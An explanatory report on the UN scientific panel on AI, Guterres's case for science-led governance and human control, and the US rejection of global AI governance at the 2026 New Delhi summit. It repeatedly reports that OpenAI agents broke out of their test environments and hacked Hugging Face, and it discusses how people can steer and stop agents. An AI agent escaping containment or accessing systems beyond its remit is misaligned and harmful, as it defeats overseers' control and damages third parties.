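# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the US Rejection of Global AI Governance at the New Delhi Summit, February 2026

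## The New Delhi summit and the two speeches

On 20 February 2026, the last day of an international summit on artificial intelligence (AI) in New Delhi, United Nations (UN) Secretary-General António Guterres said: "Our goal is to make human control a technical reality, not a slogan" (session transcript in Digital Watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026). He was there to present the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts whom the UN had appointed eight days earlier to assess research on the technology. The same day, Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the American delegation, said: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He instead invited governments to join an American export programme through which they could buy AI systems and run them in their own countries (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*,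 2026).

The two men had different audiences. Guterres opened a side event on the role of science in AI governance, where the audience was friendly. UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* placed the event "on the margins" of the summit. The other speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the panel's new members; Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development; and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Nobody on the stage argued against the project, and Smith, whose company is one of the largest American companies in AI, praised the UN warmly.

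In a story published by SpaceDaily as *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), AFP reported that the panel aimed to make human control a technical reality. In the transcript, Guterres calls this "our goal" near the end of the speech, after he has finished discussing the panel and said that "science informs, but humans decide". By "our" he probably means the UN's, or everyone's. The panel's job is to study whether people can control AI systems, not to bring that control about, which is a much bigger task.

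Kratsios spoke at the summit's plenary session for governments, before the leaders issued their closing statement. He introduced his rejection of global AI governance as something the Trump administration "has now said many times". It was not a reply to Guterres, and Kratsios did not respond to Guterres's side-event speech elsewhere in his text.

### Who each man could speak for

The UN Secretary-General runs the organisation's administration and can propose, persuade and convene, but cannot commit any of the 193 member states to anything. The states decide for themselves, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can decide internal matters such as the UN's budget, what bodies to set up and who sits on them. On nearly everything else it can only make recommendations, which carry political weight but are not legally binding, unlike Security Council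 decisions, which member states have agreed to carry out. The Assembly could therefore create a scientific panel without every government's support, but could not oblige any government to act on the panel's reports.

Kratsios, who spoke for the US government, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and holds the rank of Assistant to the President, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). The office advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across federal agencies. It draws up plans and strategies but does not license or police AI companies. A House committee hearing in July 2026 illustrates its ordinary work. *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reported that Kratsios, still director, defended reforms to federal research and the Genesis Mission, a programme for which more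 than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to research with AI.

Neither man had the formal power to make rules about AI, but an American refusal matters a great deal because so much of the technology is American. Kratsios told the summit that the four largest US AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. He also said that America's leading AI platforms had a billion users, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Any international arrangement that the United States stays out of will have trouble regulating these companies, though most of the users it might want to protect live in other countries.

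### From safety to action to impact

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series that began with a much narrower purpose. In November 2023 the British government brought 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union to Bletchley Park for an "AI Safety Summit" (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. France called the third, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. India called the fourth the AI Impact Summit. It ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 and was the first in a developing country. *Sovereignty,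 safety, and scale* (2026), a Brookings piece written by participants, put attendance at 300,000 and described the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

Kratsios approved of this shift in the summits' names, though he suspected it was mostly "cosmetic". His own government had shifted further than the summits. The Biden administration had joined the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, and some of what it agreed to there closely resembles the UN panel. The Bletchley governments resolved to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI's risks. The leaders in Seoul welcomed the UN's talks on a Global Digital Compact, the agreement that later led to the panel.

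After the presidency changed hands, the United States declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Dozens of countries did sign, including China, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. He also said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (GZERO Media, 2025), and that he had come to talk about opportunity. Britain refused to sign for its own reasons. A government spokesman said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. In New Delhi, however, the United States endorsed the closing statement, the Delhi Declaration.

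### From the panel's creation to the summit

The scientific panel grew up alongside these summits and separately from them, inside the UN. Its members promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, as the United Nations recounts on the panel's website. The rest took about eighteen months, most of it in the last six:

- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly creates the panel, and with it the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and others that the panel's reports are to inform. The resolution is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), number 79/325. The Assembly adopts it without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly record, which means that no government, the American one included, insists on a count.
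- September 2025: Guterres launches the Dialogue in New York. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* he describes a system with three pillars, "policy, science and capacity".
- Early February 2026: Guterres sends the Assembly a list of 40 names for the panel.
- 12 February 2026: The Assembly appoints all 40 for three years. This time there is a vote, and the United Nations lists the United States as one of two countries against.
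- 16 February 2026: The summit opens in New Delhi.
- 19 February 2026: Guterres (2026), in *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, says that the future of AI cannot be "left to the whims of a few billionaires".
- 20 February 2026: Guterres speaks at the side event and Kratsios at the plenary.

On 20 February, the panel's members had been in place for just over a week and the panel had published nothing, so the American delegation in New Delhi could not have been objecting to its findings. Its first report was due before the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva that July.

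### Evidence, standards and rules

"Global governance of AI" can mean any shared international arrangement for steering the technology. Such an arrangement might apply, for example, to a bank that uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. Guterres mentioned credit as one area of high-stakes decisions, along with justice and healthcare.

Scientists assessing such systems would collect the existing studies and report what they show, how far they agree and what nobody has measured yet. They might look at whether bank staff who are free to overrule the system ever do so. The assessment would not require the bank to change anything.

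Engineers who write a technical standard would set out an agreed way to test the system for errors, for example, or to keep records so that a person can later work out why it turned someone down. Companies mostly follow standards by choice, because customers expect it or because it lets their products work with other companies' products.

A legislature can take the choice away by passing a binding rule. It could require the bank to let applicants challenge a refusal, and fine the bank if it did not. The equivalent between states is a treaty, which binds the governments that join it.

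Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* quotes the resolution, under which the panel is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments" of existing research. Guterres hoped the wider UN effort would go further. At the side event he talked about governments agreeing on "how to test systems and measure risk", which is a matter of standards. The United States does not object to standards as such. Kratsios rejected global governance in his speech, but he also announced an initiative to develop "industry-led" standards for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with tools and little supervision, for instance one that looks up flights, compares them and buys the ticket. Another common term in these debates is "frontier model", which means a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its day. Developers often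 build agents on top of frontier models, so worries about one tend to apply to the other.

These categories overlap in practice. A legislature can make a voluntary standard compulsory by writing it into law, and the engineers who draft standards use scientific assessments to decide what to test for. People who favour international governance say openly that it tends to grow this way. RTÉ's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) quotes Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, who told AFP during the summit that governance "typically begins with shared language: what risks matter, what thresholds are unacceptable". An official who fears eventual regulation therefore has some reason to watch these early steps. Still, most scientific reports never become law, and a government can accept the evidence while rejecting every policy that others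 would like to base on it.

### Were they talking about the same thing?

The speeches had more in common than the headlines suggested. Guterres said at the opening ceremony, "We must replace hype and fear with shared evidence," and a day later Kratsios said he wanted to "replace that fear with hope". Both men also said that poorer countries were in danger of missing out on AI. Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to give them skills, data and computing power, and Kratsios promised American financing and technical volunteers.

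Guterres and Kratsios used the word "governance" differently. Guterres meant a "science-led" approach in which governments work from common facts, test AI systems in compatible ways and keep people in charge of important decisions. He also wanted guardrails and warned that a "patchwork of rules" would raise costs and weaken safety, but he did not propose a treaty or a world regulator that day. Kratsios used the word to mean "bureaucracies and centralized control". His only UN example was the Global Dialogue, which he listed among the forums that he said keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". He did not mention the panel, although his government had voted against its members the week before.

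Kratsios may have rejected a central authority that Guterres had not asked for, in which case the two were mostly discussing different things. Or he may have understood Guterres's offer quite well and judged that shared evidence from a UN body is how a central authority gets started.

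## Guterres's case for science-led governance and human control

The problem that Guterres described in his speech of 20 February was ignorance. AI innovation was "moving at the speed of light", UN News quotes him as saying, and people could not yet fully understand it, "let alone govern it". Governments that do not know what AI systems can do have to guess when they write policy, and different governments guess differently. Guterres wanted them to agree on the facts first and build their rules on those. His argument had four steps:

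1. Scientists give every government the same account of what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. Guterres called this "a shared baseline of analysis".
2. Starting from that account, governments agree on how to test systems and measure risk.
3. National rules become interoperable. Each country keeps its own laws, but a company that has met one country's requirements does not have to start again in the next.
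4. Governments replace rough measures with guardrails that depend on risk, strict where a system could do serious damage and light elsewhere.

Guterres gave the example of a startup in New Delhi that can expand worldwide because countries share benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems.

The panel's job is to produce the shared account. Guterres expected governments to do the rest, with guidance from the panel and the Global Dialogue. People often compare the new panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, but the text of his speech does not mention the IPCC.

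The panel published a first version of this shared account on 1 July. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) takes its title from Guterres's welcome for the report, which covers seven areas, from economics to human rights. Guterres repeated his February argument when he opened the Dialogue in Geneva five days after the report came out (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He said that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align their tests.

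### From shared facts to shared rules

The panel met for the first time, online, soon after the New Delhi summit. Guterres told the members that their work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts", and from there to "workable solutions" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Moving from facts to solutions is much harder than establishing the facts, because a rule also depends on what people value. Governments could all accept a finding that an AI credit system wrongly turns down one reliable borrower in twenty and still disagree about whether to allow it. One might permit the system because human loan officers do worse, while another might forbid it because borrowers cannot find out why they were refused.

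On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, a short paper on one pressing issue. It covered AI agents built by OpenAI that had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Two days later the UN Security Council met to discuss the risks of frontier models, and the United States and China took opposite positions, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was objecting to global governance as an institution, so more evidence about the agents would probably not have changed his mind.

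Governments agree on some issues where their interests overlap. The Center, part of New York University, also reported a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes advanced economies moving towards a common framework for protecting children from AI. Neither development clearly depended on the panel.

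The Dialogue has produced only very general agreement so far. Its co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence" after the Geneva session, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI holds promise but also has wide-ranging implications, and another was that countries differ greatly in their infrastructure, data and skills. Few governments would dispute either point, and neither sets a rule. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes substantive agreement harder to reach. Still, one two-day meeting is a limited test. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, when the new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas.

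Guterres's plan may need less agreement than this suggests, because countries can agree on how to measure something and still set different limits. Police forces in many countries measure drivers' blood alcohol in much the same way, for example, but the legal limit varies several-fold between countries. If governments agreed on how to measure the credit system's error rate, each could set its own maximum.

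### The startup in New Delhi

The startup would benefit from such an arrangement. If it made a chatbot that answers patients' questions and wanted to sell it in Kenya and Germany, it could run a shared safety test once, in India, and show the result to regulators in both countries. They would compare the result with their own requirements, and the company would save the cost of two more rounds of testing. But the regulators would have to trust a laboratory they do not supervise, so governments would need to agree on both the test and who may run it.

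The test would also have to measure what matters in each country. In November 2026 the panel published a thematic brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its evidence that AI systems do substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass the safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. A Kenyan regulator would therefore learn little from the chatbot's English score about how it answers in Swahili. The startup would have the same difficulty at home, since India's constitution lists 22 languages.

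A country can check this itself with test questions that native speakers helped write. Governments could share the method for building and scoring these tests, while each country supplied its own questions. This would be less convenient for the startup than a single worldwide benchmark, but much better than having to satisfy regulators whose tests have nothing in common.

### "Not a brake on progress"

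Guterres said that science-led governance "is not a brake on progress" but "an accelerator for solutions". He argued that evidence would let countries identify where AI "can do the most good, the fastest" and spot effects on children or jobs early enough to prepare.

This is plausible for much of what he proposed. An assessment of existing research does not stop anyone from building anything, and exporters who face different rules in every market would gain if those rules converged. It is less convincing for the guardrails, because a guardrail that never stops or delays a product has little effect. In Geneva, for example, Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which no company should deploy a system accessible to children unless it has child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. That requirement would delay or block some products, and he evidently thought it was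 still worth having.

His better argument is that people adopt what they trust. He said in the same speech that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". That seems right, and the comparison supports careful progress, but care also delays benefits. New medicines take years to reach patients, partly because regulators demand proof that they are safe.

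Aviation and nuclear energy also have international agencies that set standards and, in the nuclear case, send inspectors. Guterres did not ask for such an agency in New Delhi, but by November he had moved some way in that direction. Addressing the Security Council on 24 November 2026, he again called for common baselines for frontier models and common ways to evaluate risk. This time he also urged governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). It is unclear from Xinhua's account who would provide the oversight or whether governments would have to accept it. Still, an official who suspected in February that shared evidence would lead to calls for shared supervision had some confirmation by November. Guterres will not pursue the idea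 himself, because he is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), and his successor may have other priorities.

### What human control requires

In New Delhi Guterres said that human control requires "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision", and gave justice, healthcare and credit as examples. He said it also requires clear accountability, "so responsibility is never outsourced to an algorithm", and that people must be able to understand how an institution reached a decision about them, challenge it and get answers. In Geneva his examples were justice, healthcare and policing, and he said that "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer".

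In a hospital that uses an AI system to rank patients by urgency, oversight means that a nurse can look at the ranking and change it. To do that well, the nurse needs enough time, some idea of why the system ranked a patient low, and no fear of punishment for disagreeing with it. Accountability means that the hospital, or a named person in it, answers for a patient who waited too long. The patient needs somewhere to complain and someone who can explain what happened. Engineers can help, for instance by making the system keep records. But most of this depends on managers, staffing and the law, so human control of this kind is only partly a "technical reality".

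AI agents raise a different problem because they may act before anyone has looked at what they are about to do. Control here is closer to an engineering matter of whether people can steer an agent, limit what it can reach and stop it. A common test could help show whether they can, but developers would still have to build any controls that are missing. Testing also has risks. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI itself had started, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Tests can improve control only indirectly. If buyers or regulators reject systems that fail, developers have a reason to look for a fix, though there may not be one yet.

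The panel only studies control, but it can still help by working out what "meaningful" oversight means in practice, gathering the studies on whether human reviewers catch errors, comparing testing methods, and telling governments which methods of control don't exist yet. It cannot redesign a company's agents, give the nurse more time or give a borrower the right to appeal.

At the panel's first meeting, Guterres described its work as "a disciplined foundation that others can build on". He also told the members that they were independent of every government, company and institution, "including the United Nations". They are therefore free to conclude that present methods cannot achieve human control as he defines it, which would be awkward for the UN but very useful for governments to know.

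Although the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, Guterres used his Geneva speech to call for a ban under international law on weapons that select and kill people without human control, which he described as "morally repugnant". He took this position without waiting for the science. Hickok and colleagues recall that he had been saying AI "must always be under human control" since at least 2024, before the panel existed. His commitment to human control is moral. Governments can use evidence to work out how to achieve it and what trade-offs it would involve, but they could accept all of that evidence without sharing his commitment.

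### The opening-ceremony speech and the Global Fund on AI

Guterres's speech at the opening ceremony on 19 February was more about power and money than about science. In the same sentence as his remark about billionaires, he said that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". He said the panel's experts came from every region and all countries would have a voice in the Dialogue. But he warned that without investment, many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", so he proposed the $3 billion Global Fund on AI for developing countries.

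The fund matters to the argument he made the next day because a government without trained staff cannot run a shared test or check the results of a foreign company's test. Many governments are far from having this capacity. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and neither did 84 per cent of the least developed countries, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

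That report, which Guterres submitted to the General Assembly in July 2025, explains how the fund might work. Governments and philanthropic foundations would voluntarily provide most of the money. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the spending, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. The countries with the least AI capacity would have priority. Over two to four years, an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could bring a group of them to a stage that typically includes a national strategy, some computing power in universities or ministries, and early trials in fields such as health and farming. The fund could close once it had met its goals. In New Delhi, Guterres asked for the full $3 billion.

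He called $3 billion "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", which is true of any company with annual revenue above $300 billion. It is also about 0.4 per cent of what the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026, by Kratsios's figures. The money exists, but nobody is obliged to contribute it. One suggestion in the 2025 report was that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate.

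Guterres said that the General Assembly had "encouraged" his call. In the Global Digital Compact, the Assembly had asked him for voluntary financing options that took account of an earlier expert group's proposal for such a fund, but it had not agreed to set one up. The UN's tracking page for this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone, the delivery of the 2025 report, and marks it as completed.

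In Geneva on 6 July 2026, Guterres said he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations for the fund. Later that month he was still promising to present them soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By early December the fund had apparently not opened.

At the opening ceremony Guterres also mentioned a companion project that has made more progress, a network of national centres to help developing countries build their AI skills. The network formally began work in Geneva on 5 July, with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Institutions from China, India and Senegal led the preparations. The members plan to develop training courses together and widen access to computing power and data. The network may have come first partly because sharing courses costs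 far less than buying computers.

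## How the UN panel is appointed and does its work

In 2023 Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI to study how countries might cooperate on governing the technology. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed the scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the panel. Unlike the advisory body, which was temporary and advised Guterres on policy, the panel is a standing body of the General Assembly that assesses research.

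Governments accepted both proposals in the Global Digital Compact that September and left the details for later talks, led by Spain and Costa Rica. The hardest subject was the panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could guide its administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. Governments also wanted to protect it from UN agencies, which compete with one another for donors' money and for control of AI work.

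The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so they settled for a vague text, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. That same morning, the American delegation demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have done the same with the panel's resolution, but it waited until the members came up for appointment six months later.

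### What resolution 79/325 requires

Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It has no power to inspect a company or demand its data. It must give governments one summary report a year that is policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning it should provide evidence relevant to a decision without recommending what to decide. The panel can also issue thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. It presents the annual report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs take governments' questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

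At the first of these question sessions, on 19 June 2026, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, asked what recommendations the panel was considering on access to technology. Bengio replied that it would make none, because recommendations would quickly politicise its work, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

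The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two can share a nationality, or come from the same institution, and UN employees cannot serve. The Secretary-General must choose members for their expertise while balancing regions, sexes and disciplines. He must also give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate, but no government has a right to a seat.

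Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so while they serve. The resolution does not disqualify anyone for having a conflict of interest, set rules for when a member should sit out a discussion, or require anyone to publish the disclosures. Donations to the panel, however, must be made public.

The Assembly limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. Guterres seemed to want a broader scope. When a journalist asked him about the use of AI in Gaza, he said he hoped the panel would help clarify how AI was being turned into a weapon (Guterres, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). That hope is hard to reconcile with the resolution. The panel can assess whether AI agents can break into computer networks,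 for example, because criminals might use them to do so, but it is not supposed to assess how armies use them.

The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel during a review of the Global Digital Compact planned for 2027, well before the members' terms end. Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but if they disliked them, they could close the panel or rewrite its mandate.

### Choosing the 40 members

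Anyone except a UN employee could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Applicants filled in a form in English and sent a CV of up to three pages. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described the position as unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for every place.

Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology; UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The review was not independent of the UN, though it may have been independent of governments and companies. The same three bodies later provided staff for the panel.

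Guterres submitted his 40 nominees to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026, and it voted eight days later. The United States requested a recorded vote, arguing that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. There were 117 votes in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote. The panel members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

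The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government could not vote against one person alone. Ukraine's delegate, for example, supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. He said this person had close links with Russian institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, which suggested a conflict of interest.

The only Russian on the panel is Andrei Neznamov. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes him as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, a large Russian bank, and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. He holds a senior post but does not run the bank. Ukraine still had reason to question his independence, because it is harder to be independent of a government that owns your employer. The resolution, however, allowed him to serve if he disclosed the job. Other members are also close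 to their governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

Britain's delegate urged the panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures. He argued that people would use the reports widely only if they trusted the panel's independence and rigour.

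The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, the most the resolution allows. This limit covers nationality but not place of work. Eight members list a post at an American university, though only two of them sit on the panel as Americans. Princeton alone employs two, from Latvia and Senegal. The United States is therefore well represented on a panel it voted against. This also weakens the panel's claim to geographical balance somewhat, though a researcher who grew up in Senegal may well notice things an American colleague would miss.

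### From the first meeting to the first report

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian, won the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, and is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

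Bengio explained the drafting process to the Assembly in June. The members chose seven themes and set up a working group for each. They then ranked the groups and picked the one where they thought they could contribute most. In each group, a volunteer kept the work on schedule and circulated drafts but had no extra say over the content. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met weekly.

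In April the members met for three days in Madrid and agreed on the structure of the report. They also formed a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions and coordinate between the groups. Its weekly meetings were open to the rest of the panel. Most members attended two or three meetings a week on top of their normal jobs.

The members wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures through May, Ressa said at its launch on 1 July (transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*). That is very quick for an international assessment, and is partly why they called the report "preliminary". They plan to finish the first full annual report in time for the Dialogue's next session in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's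 *Preliminary Report* page.

The rush left little time for outside criticism. The panel describes the July report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and in June Bengio was still talking about "potentially" setting up a mechanism for this consultation. The resolution lets the panel consult outsiders informally but does not require outside review of its drafts.

### How the members handle disagreement

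In Madrid the members discussed what to do if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the entire report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would record any refusal at the end. No member could veto the majority's view, and in the event nobody refused to sign off.

The published report represents a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point in it, according to a disclaimer (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The disclaimer also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

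Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that people with very different backgrounds move towards the centre when they have to agree, so the most contested claims need the most evidence. At the launch she described the report as the minimum all the members agreed on. That description doesn't quite fit the disclaimer or Bengio's account, in which the panel sometimes kept to points that "a sufficient majority" supported. If a majority is enough, the report may contain statements that some members think are wrong or exaggerated.

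The sign-off also gives readers little information about how much members agree on any particular claim, because a member who doubts two sentences in a long report is unlikely to refuse to sign the whole thing. If 25 members thought a certain harm was likely and 15 thought it was improbable, all 40 could accept a sentence saying that the harm "may" occur, and a minister reading it would not know that the panel was split.

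Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made a similar complaint a week after the report came out. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel's job includes documenting disagreement, but that it had smoothed over its own. They wanted it to set out the competing views with the evidence for each, and to use consistent terms for how confident it is. They also asked how much agreement counts as a consensus, which seems a fair question, since "broad" does not specify an amount.

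### Who pays and who does the office work

The Assembly asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources" while the UN was short of money. When a journalist pointed this out on 4 February, Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for a purpose of such global interest.

The preliminary report acknowledges money and other help from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without these donors. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, which he considered vital.

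Naming the donors partly meets the Assembly's requirement for openness. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the report omits how much each donor gave, what was cash and what was help in kind, and whether there were conditions. They also find it awkward that a panel warning about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". They would prefer donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody could link a government's money to a particular piece of work. They say they have no evidence that donors have captured the panel. Money from this fund is common in the field. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, discloses grants from the Omidyar Network.

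The secretariat's members come from the UN system. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, coordinates it, and eight people from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting, and nine others from five UN bodies serve as rapporteurs.

According to Oweke, governments had wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, and they did not want the digital office in charge. The resolution therefore refers to expertise from across the UN system. Guterres brought in other agencies but had Gill coordinate them, and the UN now says the secretariat's role includes "substantive support as requested by the Panel".

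The panel has some protection against influence from its own staff. The drafters answer to the panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters, although the report does not mention a similar rule for the rapporteurs. The UN also states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Tucker and colleagues still want a clearer separation because the digital office has its own policy goals. Their case is reasonable, since a secretariat can influence a report without editing it, for instance by setting the agenda or choosing which papers to circulate first.

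### Company ties

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of corporate influence with these members, and notes that critics have accused some such companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

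Many panel members besides these four have commercial ties. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, though he now directs a research laboratory. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is still its chief science officer. Several others have founded or run smaller AI businesses.

It makes sense to include such people because much of the best knowledge about advanced AI is inside companies, and a panel without it could make basic mistakes. The four work for different companies and make up a tenth of the panel, so they could not push through a conclusion that the others rejected. But they could have more influence on a single chapter. If each member joined one working group, the groups averaged fewer than six members, and one well-informed person can persuade five others, whether or not that person is right.

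At the June meeting the European Union asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, given how many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that members disclose their interests continuously, the panel has confidentiality arrangements, support staff have limited roles, and few people can see the panel's documents or attend its meetings. She said members discuss concerns about undue influence among themselves. All members have also promised, as UN "experts on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source.

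These measures should help against direct interference, but they are less useful against unintended bias. A researcher at Google DeepMind may share her colleagues' assumptions about which problems matter, even if she never receives an instruction about the panel. An academic whose laboratory depends on company grants may be in the same position.

AI developers can also influence the panel through the evidence it uses. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warns about developers assessing the safety of their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on tests by developers or groups close to them. The panel often has no better evidence, because companies know the most about their own models, but it could say more about how it corrects for their influence.

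Tucker and colleagues also think the panel's emphasis on advanced models and catastrophic risk reflects the interests of its best-known members. According to Bengio, the whole panel chose the themes of the working groups and looked for the issues that mattered most to policymakers. Both explanations could be true, but without a published account of how the members ranked the topics, outsiders cannot tell how much the choice depended on the evidence and how much on who the members were.

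### Faster briefs and lighter review

Thematic briefs let the panel respond to events between annual reports. Oweke says the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the reports. The resolution does not set a standard of review for either, so the difference depends on how the panel decides to review them.

Publishing briefs quickly has advantages. In June the EU asked how a panel that reports yearly would keep up with such a fast-changing technology, and suggested nine subjects for briefs. The panel's September brief on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face would have been much less useful in May 2027. The difference in scrutiny between briefs and the yearly report may also be small so far, since the members wrote the July report in weeks and before any wide consultation.

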